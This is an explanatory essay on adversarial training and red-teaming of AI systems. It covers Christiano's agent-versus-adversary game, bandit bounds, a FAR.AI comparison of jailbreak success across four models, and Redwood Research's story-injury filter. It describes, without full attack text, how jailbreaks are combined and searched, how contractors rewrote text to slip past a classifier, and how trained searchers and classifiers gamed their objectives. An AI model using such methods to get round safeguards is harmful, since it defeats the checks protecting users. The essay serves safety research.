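The practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary B, which learns to find failures. A plays the agent and B plays the environment. For the car, B might control the weather, the road markings and the other traffic in a simulator. Developers choose a number N, and before each real episode the players follow these steps:

1. Set the count of clean games to zero.
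2. A and B take turns to move until they have produced a transcript.
3. If the transcript is catastrophic, B has won. Add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, and return to step 1.
4. If the transcript isn't catastrophic, A has won. Add the transcript to B's training data with a reward of −1.
5. Add one to the count. If it is still below N, return to step 2. Otherwise, start the real episode.

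One loss resets the count to zero, so A has to win N games in a row. If N = 1,000, a car that crashes in game 999 has to learn from the crash and start again.

The rewards encourage B to concentrate on situations that A handles badly. If low sun makes the car slow to react, B will use low sun more often, and may then add a parked van that hides the crossing. B gains nothing from nonsense inputs, because the oracle doesn't count implausible transcripts as catastrophic.

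A earns nothing for getting through a game without a catastrophe, and its ordinary reward comes only from real episodes. A car that never left the garage would beat any adversary, so A needs the reward from real trips to learn to drive at all, while the games train it not to drive dangerously.

### What N clean games show

After N clean games, developers know that this version of B failed to beat this version of A N times in a row. They can also put a statistical limit on how often B would win if the two kept playing, but that limit covers only the situations B creates. A could still fail in other situations or against a more skilful adversary.

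The method therefore depends on Christiano's explicit hope that if B can't produce a catastrophic transcript, the real environment can't either. B has to be at least as good as the real environment at triggering A's failures, but it doesn't have to find every failure or predict the exact accident that would have happened there. For example, training a car on a sofa in the road is enough if it also teaches the car to stop for a mattress.

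B has some advantages over nature, because it is trying to make the car fail and can return to a weakness and make it worse. But the fleet in the earlier example has a million chances to fail each day, and it may meet situations that a simulator can't represent. For example, a mattress might slide off a lorry in fog while a cyclist is overtaking, and B's simulator might not include mattresses. Some failures also depend on inputs that no adversary can feasibly construct.

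Christiano later illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find the 24th failure, and a thousand years would add only ten more. If time on the road counts the same as time spent searching, a million cars driving continuously for a year would run into about 20 failures that the one-year search had missed. The numbers are invented, but they show how diminishing returns in the search could leave failures to appear in deployment. In 2016 he already thought that the game had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own, though he expected it to combine well with other techniques.

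### Safety at equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later proved a safety result for a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and the attacker's objective is to make that score as low as possible. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

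To prove this, suppose that at equilibrium the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could hold the score at −1 by sending that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could raise the score to 0 or more by refusing to answer anything. It would therefore have a reason to change its strategy, which contradicts the assumption that the players were at an equilibrium.

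At equilibrium, the attacker is already doing as well as any attacker could, so developers no longer have to hope that it is good enough. The difficulty is now reaching the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't guarantee. "Safe" also means safe according to the scoring model, which can be wrong.

*MAGIC* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in which the attacker moves first. The result requires that every prompt have a safe fallback answer and that the defender respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker isn't expected to send. Training doesn't naturally produce such a defender, because it gives feedback only on the prompts the attacker sends. A safe fallback is also easier to provide for a chatbot, which can refuse any request, than for a car, which may have no safe move left once it has entered a blind corner at 60 miles per hour.

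### Where the convergence argument breaks

The argument that the loop stops assumes that A can learn a safe policy. Suppose a small vision network can't tell a plastic bag from a crouching toddler at dusk, so it has to treat them alike. If it drives on, it will hit the toddler, and if it brakes hard for every bag, it will cause a pile-up on a motorway. Correcting either failure brings back the other, so the loop never ends. The halving learner would at least run out of candidates, which would show that none was safe. Developers who train a neural network get no such signal, so they can't easily tell an impossible task from one that needs more training.

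Training may also fail to find a safe policy even if one exists. Christiano's argument assumes that A is competent, meaning that it learns from the transcripts added to its data. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to do this, because their losses aren't convex. One crash among ten million ordinary trips hardly changes the average loss, so the network may not fit the crash unless developers give it extra weight. Or it may fit the new crash but forget an old one. The search then keeps finding failures that the loop was supposed to remove.

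If A can't learn a safe policy, a competent adversary will keep finding failures and the car won't be deployed. This is expensive but harmless, as long as the developers don't lose patience and lower N.

An adversary that stops improving is more dangerous, because the loop then ends too early and the car is released with failures still unfixed. B is most likely to stall just as the remaining failures become rare. It learns from the difference between games it won and games it lost, so when it loses every game, it gets the same −1 each time and can't tell which attempt came closest. An adversary can also keep repeating similar attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an attacker that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI has used about as much computing power on this kind of game as on some of its largest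 reinforcement-learning runs. Training against many defenders at once produced more varied attacks, but *GPT-Red* still describes robustness as "far from solved".

A can also win by making its failures harder to find without making them rarer. Many early defences for image classifiers only hid failures from adversaries that used one particular search method, and stronger adversaries soon found them.

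### Bandit learning with catastrophes

One early variant replaces the hope about B with a quantitative assumption, which makes it possible to prove a bound. *Online Learning 2: Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, the 2016 follow-up based on Jessica Taylor's idea, treats choosing a policy as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has K machines and learns how well each one pays only by playing it. Here the machines are K driving policies. The learner may test them in an exploration phase, where catastrophes do no harm, and must then choose one to deploy.

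For each policy and input, let R be the reward, here between 0 and 1, and let C be the risk of catastrophe. The learner wants a high average value of

M = R − C/θ,

where θ is the tolerance for risk. With θ = 10⁻⁶, a catastrophe costs a million points, which is the wide range of payoffs that slows a standard algorithm down.

The remedy is to look for danger where it is likely to be. Let p be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and let qᵢ be the distribution of inputs on which policy i has catastrophes. Nobody knows qᵢ, but the learner has a guess q̂ᵢ, which acts as the red team. The guess must contain what the post calls a grain of truth:

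q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a for every input x.

With a = 100, an input that accounts for half of a policy's catastrophes must have a probability of at least 0.5% under the guess. Most of the guess's probability can fall on harmless inputs, as long as no dangerous input is left out. The learner must also know p, and at least one policy must carry no risk on any input.

In each test of policy i, the learner draws an ordinary input x from p to measure the reward, and a suspicious input x′ from q̂ᵢ to measure the risk. It multiplies the measured risk by p(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′), which corrects for having chosen a suspicious input on purpose. (This is importance sampling.) The penalty has a cap, so the score for one test is

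S = R(x) − min{a(1 + m), p(x′)C(x′)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)θ)},

where m is how far below the best policy the final choice may fall. A standard bandit algorithm, Median Elimination, then uses the scores to narrow the policies down to one.

The cap reduces the penalty for a terrible policy, but it is still high enough that any policy with an unacceptable risk has an average score more than m below 0. A policy with no risk always has an average score of at least 0. The proof shows that any policy within m of the best average score has a true catastrophe probability below (1 + m)θ.

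To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the standard approach needs about K(1 + 1/θ)² ln(1/δ)/m² tests, and the new one about K(1 + a(1 + m))² ln(1/δ)/m². With ten policies, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and leaving out a constant factor, that gives:

| Risk tolerance θ | Tests with ordinary inputs only | Tests with a guess, a = 100 | Tests with a better guess, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁵ |
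| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁵ |

The tolerance no longer affects the number of tests. A tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ would be strict enough for the fleet that makes a million trips a day. In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, Taylor called this the main idea of the post and said the squared dependence on *a* was almost certainly unnecessary.

The usefulness of this bound depends on a. If the guess gives zero probability to a situation in which some policy kills people, no finite a is large enough, and there is no bound. A developer who knows nothing could spread the guess evenly over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of the earlier example, but a might then have to be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, which would make the search impossible again. The number of tests also grows in proportion to K, because testing one policy gives no information about the others. With 2²⁰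 policies and a = 100, the learner would need about 6 × 10¹² tests, whereas the halving algorithm needs at most 20 catastrophes, not counting the work of finding them.

A sequel, *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, doesn't assume a known input distribution or use a separate exploration phase. An opponent sets the rewards and risks on each trip. The learner picks a policy, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to explore or deploy. When it explores, it observes the reward and risk but earns nothing. When it deploys, it earns a payoff it doesn't observe. Over T trips, both its regret and the number of trips it spends exploring are of order T^(5/6), again regardless of the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, it explores on 10% of trips when T is a million and 1% when T is a trillion.

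The learner needs an estimate of how often to explore, and the estimate must never be too low. If a policy would be too dangerous on the next trip, the estimate has to make exploration certain. In effect, something must recognise the danger before the learner meets it. According to the post, such estimates would probably require a lot of data, perhaps labelled by people or produced in simulations. The method also still requires a policy that carries no risk, which a self-driving car can't get simply by staying still, though many other systems can.

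*Learning When Not to Learn* also does without harmless exploration. Its learner has no mentor to ask, and a single action can do unlimited damage, but the learner can abstain. The paper proves that some versions of this problem are impossible to solve, and gives a cautious algorithm whose regret is sublinear for any fixed input distribution. Because the learner can't make mistakes safely, it again has to rely on the input distribution staying fixed.

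## What a red-team exercise involves

In Christiano's game between agent and adversary, the rules set what the adversary may do, who decides whether something is a catastrophe, and when play stops. People who test a real system have to settle these points themselves, usually with a deadline and a budget. They define which failures count, choose whom the testers will imitate, recruit and instruct a team, and search for failures. They then judge what they found, fix the system, test it again and report the results.

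### Defining the failures

Suppose a car company asks a red team to look for dangerous driving. One tester may report a car that brakes late, while another reports only cars that hit someone. If the company instead asks for trips where the car goes 20 miles per hour over the limit in a residential area, the testers will agree on what counts, but they probably won't report that the car doesn't yield to ambulances.

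For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate sets of test inputs for language models. Some interviewees treated red-teaming as open exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories, depending partly on their field. They tended to define risk without much regard to who would use a model, in what setting and over how long a conversation, although some harms arise only over many turns or in exchanges that mix languages.

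Company policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their policies mostly cover categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It makes sense to test for these because they are among the worst harms anyone has thought of, but a red team that works from such a list has little reason to look for a catastrophe that isn't on it. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

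In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared the safeguards of leading models using 360 requests that no model should fulfil (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). There were 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests have a plainly harmful aim. The other half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated reason for asking. FAR.AI included these because an attacker can easily get around a definition of harmful requests that depends on stated intent by leaving the intent out.

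Two outside specialists rated each technical question. They mostly agreed about biology, nuclear threats and cyberattacks, but less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. Christiano's oracle would have to classify each such case as catastrophic or not.

### Choosing whom to imitate

A red team for a car could imitate a prankster who puts up fake road signs, or a former engineer who knows the software. The engineer would find failures that the prankster could not trigger, so the choice of attacker limits which failures the team can find.

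Organisers must also decide what access the testers get. With black-box access, testers see only what the system does. White-box access also lets them inspect the numbers inside the model and use a program to calculate from those numbers which change to an input would bring the model closer to failing. Other choices include how many attempts the testers may make, whether the system's filters are on, and whether they are testing a chatbot or an agent that can act through other software.

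Christiano's adversary has better access than most human red teams, since it controls everything the car observes and can return to a near miss any number of times. A team that tests a chatbot may have only a few days, while real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model stays in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams from outside a company often have limited access, though they can notice things the company's own testers miss.

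Christiano's adversary also stands in for an ordinary environment, where nobody is trying to make the car crash. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that people who red-team language models mostly imagine a malicious person trying to break the system. FAR.AI, for example, imitated a low-effort attacker who could only send messages to a model. This is a sensible way to test for misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would do something catastrophic while working for an honest user.

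### Recruiting and instructing the team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics, but deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were talking to.

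At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies nearly doubled the chance of catching a rare failure. The workers' choices also gave Anthropic data for training a model to score how harmful a reply was.

The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. The hardest to attack was a system that generated 16 replies and kept the two least harmful, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed sets of questions, but here it made the model no harder for people to attack than a plain language model. People, unlike a fixed set of questions, can change their approach when the first attempt fails.

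About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Those 50 workers' habits therefore shaped most of the results. About two thirds of the workers who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the national share, but Ganguli and colleagues didn't know what subjects any of them were expert in. Workers without medical expertise can recognise an insult but may miss a dangerous mistake in medical advice.

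Later exercises have varied widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on programs. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks, and the testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals.

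### Ways of searching

Domain experts know which outputs would be dangerous, and experienced red-teamers know which approaches tend to work. Both are scarce, so a company may get a few hundred good attempts from them instead of tens of thousands. Some companies have still put in a lot of human effort. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic described testing one set of filters with thousands of hours of red-teaming.

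Public contests bring in people the organisers would not have thought to hire. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) cites a 2023 event at the hacker convention DEF CON and a competition to find hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in language models. Because the organisers know how many triggers they planted, they can count how many the contestants missed, which they can't do with natural failures. Prizes can narrow the search, since contestants have little reason to report a failure that earns no points.

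Language models can write test inputs much more cheaply than people can. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried this on a 280-billion-parameter chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive answers. The team first had the question writer continue a list of questions to ask someone, until it had half a million different ones. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

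Perez and colleagues then used these failures to find more. They trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the question writer had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty for departing from its original style kept the questions more varied, but they drew offensive replies less often.

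This approach works best for failures that are already fairly common. At a failure rate of 3.7%, the first batch contains thousands of examples to learn from. If only one question in a million caused a failure, there would be a 61% chance that half a million questions produced none, in which case the later training would have no examples to learn from.

Human and automatic searches also find different kinds of questions. Paid testers had written questions for an earlier dataset, and 36% of these were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of the first half million automatic questions and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. The automatic search relied more on innocent questions, which an ordinary user is more likely to ask.

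Automatic optimisation fits an input to one system. A program tries an input, measures how close the system came to failing, changes the input and tries again, sometimes using white-box access to choose the change. Timm and colleagues say that such methods can be particularly effective against well-defended models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They also take a lot of computation, because the program has to search again for each new target. Some of the inputs they find are strings that no ordinary user would type but an attacker could paste in, so these matter more in a test for misuse than in a test of everyday reliability.

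### Judging the finds

Tens of thousands of outputs are too many for experts to read, so most large exercises use a quicker way to judge them. Ganguli and colleagues had the attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4. Perez and colleagues used a trained classifier and warned that it might raise false alarms and miss real failures. People can check the flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but nobody reads the failures the classifier misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more of these failures but also gives people more false alarms to check.

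FAR.AI's judge automatically scored each reply on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success for the attacker. To measure how often the judge was wrong, FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

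Those misses make the test stricter on attackers than it looks. FAR.AI counted an attack as reliable if the judge recorded success on at least 75% of the requests in an area. If the judge's error rates were the same for every attack, an attack that actually worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to score 75%. The error rates probably vary between attacks, so these figures are rough, but FAR.AI may well have failed to count as reliable many attacks that worked most of the time. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right given how large the differences were.

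### Comparing four models' safeguards

The comparison covered the flagship models of four companies as of mid-July 2026. FAR.AI started with 67 techniques for jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

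To limit the cost, the team tested in three rounds. It first tried every attack on eight requests in each area on each model, for a total of 240,000 attempts. If an attack worked on at least half of an area's requests, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, the team tried it on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. It also estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

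| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The estimated cost for Grok was $24 for cyberattacks alone. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the components of some successful attacks with a search engine in about fifteen minutes.

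Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks the red-teamer chose. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so tailored attacks might have worked even better.

The conditions were nearly the same for all four models, though the announcement calls them identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and gave it a lower limit on answer length. It also ran the first round on Claude and GPT with a medium amount of reasoning, while Gemini and Grok used their highest setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put Claude and GPT, the models that resisted, at a disadvantage. These differences don't come close to explaining the gap between 63 and zero.

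The comparison has more important limits. FAR.AI left out automatic optimisation, so it tested only attacks that don't adapt to the target. It also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped a real attacker. A confident description of a procedure that doesn't work would therefore count as a failure of the safeguards, although it might do no harm.

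### Fixing, retesting and reporting

AI companies retrain on what red teams find, as in Christiano's scheme, but they often build protection around the model as well. Timm and colleagues recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs and monitoring its reasoning and internal signals, so that a request that gets past one layer may still fail at another. They say the strongest safeguards they tested seem to come from more than a year of work on such layers, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. However, a filter doesn't remove the failure from the model, so the model can still fail if the filter breaks or somebody runs the model without it.

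Companies sometimes act directly on what outside testers find. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its tests of GPT-5 and a separate test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas led OpenAI and Google to make fixes.

Developers then have to test the system again with new attacks. If a car fails because of one fake sign, the developer could teach it to ignore that exact sign, and it would then pass the old test. FAR.AI adapted published techniques instead of copying them because it expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. Some companies haven't done so. *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study from May 2026, found that a public jailbreak for the previous version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro still worked unchanged on the new one.

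Retesting also has to cover more than the area that failed. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. The tests were only two weeks apart, so SpaceXAI probably made the improvement in biology on its own and not in response to FAR.AI.

Publishing the results creates a conflict between safety and openness. FAR.AI removed details of successful attacks from the public version of its report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers publish their complete instructions and others withhold them to prevent misuse. Some say they did red-teaming but don't describe the instructions. Readers of those reports can't tell whether a finding of "no serious failures"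 followed an hour of casual questions or a month of expert work.

### How repeatable the results are

According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome of a red-team exercise can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. Two teams could test the same car for the same two weeks, and one could report three failures and the other thirty, without either making a mistake. Bengio and colleagues also cite researchers who question whether red-teaming can give reliable, reproducible results.

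FAR.AI's comparison suggests that findings about where a model is weak are more reproducible than counts of its failures. Random search and the expert produced very different numbers of jailbreaks. But when the team ranked ten combinations of model and area by how often attacks succeeded, the rankings from the two searches were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, which may explain some of the agreement. A team with different methods might find different weak points.

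Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by varying them while keeping the attacker the same. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. They named each harm at three levels of detail, from broad to very specific, which gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model used each set to write 100 attacks, which it then refined against five target models, for a planned total of 22,500 attempts. After the team removed attempts with faulty replies, 20,812 remained, and another model judged them.

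| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of naming a harm more specifically depended on the harm and the target. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm broadly, compared with about 5% when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit mentions of severe harms triggered refusals that vaguer attacks avoided. For psychological harm, very specific instructions worked best overall.

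They also used their statistical model to compare how much the instructions and the target affected success. A typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by a factor of about 1.24. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test. The main patterns also appeared when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target.

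The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. The experimenters chose the kind of harm and how specifically to name it, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions. Those five sets also differ in other ways, so even thousands of attacks can't isolate the effect of including examples. Asking for psychological harm instead of physical harm changes what the team is testing as well as the wording. The attackers were also programs. People might respond less to small changes in wording, or they might respond more, since confusing instructions can make a person lose interest.

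If a car company gives its testers examples of crashes caused by fake signs, they may find more failures involving signs and fewer involving weather. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is safer should give the testers of both versions the same instructions, but should vary the instructions to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

A standard test avoids much of this variation. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that measures a system's safety in ordinary use and then under attack, using the same criteria for both. Different laboratories can run such a test and compare their results. But a fixed test doesn't let testers follow up an unexpected weakness, and developers can prepare for the test in advance, so it complements an open search rather than replacing it.

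### What a clean exercise shows

A red-team exercise that turns up no failures shows only that one team, with its particular instructions, access and time, found nothing that its judge recognised as a failure.

When testers choose attacks at random from a pool, they can estimate an upper limit on the share that would work. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in the pool would work in the same test. FAR.AI's pool held more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of working attacks.

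The estimate of more than $14,000 has the same weakness. It is a lower limit that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so a larger clean test would have produced a higher figure. The announcement calls the result "not a certificate of safety". Even if an attacker had to spend $14,000, that wouldn't deter a well-funded group.

The expert's 500 attacks give no such limit, because the expert didn't choose them at random. They may still be the more reassuring evidence. They succeeded 77% of the time on Grok but never on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two models at least resist the methods a skilled person would try early on.

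A red-team exercise that finds no failures can be badly misleading if the search was weak. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but when they used three attack strategies, 98% to 100% of their attempts succeeded in every area.

The reason the search stopped also matters. Under Christiano's rule of N clean games, testing can't end just after a failure. Many real exercises end when time or money runs out, and if the team was still finding new failures on the last day, there are almost certainly more. A report that gave the date each failure was found would let readers see whether new failures had become rarer.

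An exercise also doesn't measure the failure rate in deployment. A red team looks for unusual inputs on purpose, so a 40% success rate doesn't mean that 40% of users will see a failure. If the team finds nothing, some of a million daily users may still see one. To estimate the deployment rate from the results, developers need to know how often the inputs that cause failures occur in ordinary use. They also need the system to behave the same way after deployment as it did in the test, which is less certain for a model that can recognise a test.

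## What happened when models were trained on their failures

Christiano suggested the project that most closely tested his 2016 proposal, Redwood Research's attempt to build a program that writes stories in which no character is injured. The team chose injuries more or less arbitrarily, but it wanted a rule that ordinary people could judge and small models could mostly follow, so that it could push reliability much further than machine-learning researchers usually do.

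### The story filter

The story program was a language model that the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain a new injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another, up to 100 times for each story excerpt.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. About 10% of the snippets were injurious. To make the classifier cautious, they counted every "unsure" label as an injury.

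A low threshold made the system even more cautious, but a filter that is too strict can ruin the stories. The team asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If filtering did no damage, people would prefer the filtered sentence 50% of the time. The team chose the lowest threshold, about 0.002, at which it could be confident that people would prefer the filtered sentence more than 48% of the time. At that threshold, the system discarded more than half of the sentences it generated, and people still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time.

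Ziegler and colleagues say much of their system's reliability came from being able to set such strict thresholds, and they don't know whether this would carry over to other tasks.

To measure how often the system failed, the team collected 100,033 random snippets, and contractors found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%. The first classifier, which had not yet had any adversarial training, missed two of those. Ziegler and colleagues then corrected for excerpts where the filter rejects most sentences. The system keeps trying on such excerpts until something passes, so a simple count gives them too little weight. The corrected failure rate was 0.003%, about 800 times lower than without the filter. Ordinary training and a strict threshold were enough to achieve this reduction.

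### Three sources of failures

Contractors first wrote failures by hand. A web page showed them the classifier's score for anything they typed, and they could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 but they thought it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples. The team then had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrase these snippets, and kept 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.

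For the last batch, the team built a tool to help contractors rewrite snippets that contained an obvious injury. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up a list of replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Contractors could often get an injury past the classifier by changing a few words. This added 4,904 examples.

Other contractors labelled everything and found that many of the supposed failures were harmless. Only 46% of the handwritten snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites contained an injury. GPT-3 had probably often removed the injury when it changed the wording.

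The team let contractors write sentences that the story generator would almost never produce. This was partly for convenience and partly because a future AI system might deliberately look for gaps in a filter, in which case even very unlikely gaps would matter. But as a result, many of the examples had little in common with failures in ordinary use.

### What adversarial training changed

For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers on the same number of snippets, replacing some ordinary snippets with adversarial ones at each step. Any difference between the classifiers would then come from the kind of data, not the amount.

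| Training data | Adversarial snippets added | Injuries missed in the random test | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 0 | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0030% |
| Plus handwritten failures | 1,492 | 3 of 2,447 | 0.0049% |
| Plus paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0034% |
| Plus rewrites made with the tool | 4,904 | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0022% |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the failure rate on random inputs. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0 to 0.007% for the first classifier and from 0 to 0.006% for the last, and Ziegler and colleagues think the true uncertainty is larger. At the final failure rate, a program that wrote a million sentences a day would still produce about 20 a day in which a character is injured.

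The remaining misses were mostly mild. In one that got past the final classifier, a character says that somebody didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt or just drunk. The final classifier caught the only miss that the researchers called clearly injurious, a reference to a character who had died, which is encouraging but is only one snippet.

Deliberate attacks did become harder. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes (24 to 29) in the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is less certain and could be anywhere from 31 to 67. Ziegler and colleagues also found that attacks on the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had probably not introduced many new weaknesses.

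The tool helped less than the team first thought. In an early trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, about a tenfold difference. In the later experiment, the difference was 1.5 to 1.7 times. Deliberately looking for failures mattered far more than the tool did. The team estimated that finding one by labelling random outputs would have cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for a contractor with the tool.

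### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 the team published a much less favourable account of the project and said its original announcement had been too positive in tone. The team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the random failure rate, and people could still find terrible failures. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, below the 0.18% threshold.

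The classifier had also failed to learn much from its adversarial examples. With the threshold set at 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the rewrites held out of training, although contractors had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Its extra robustness therefore came from slightly higher scores, which were enough to cross a very low threshold. The team suspected that much of the gain came from signs of the contractors' attacks, perhaps including the odd phrasing produced by swapping words one at a time. A classifier that relies on such signs gets better at spotting contractors' work but not at recognising injuries. Christiano's argument that the search will eventually run out of failures depends on the learner learning from each one, which this classifier apparently did not do.

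The team had told contractors to get the lowest score they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. It suggested rewarding them for describing the worst injuries instead and giving them better tools. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. It recommended collecting them in many small batches and retraining the classifier after each one.

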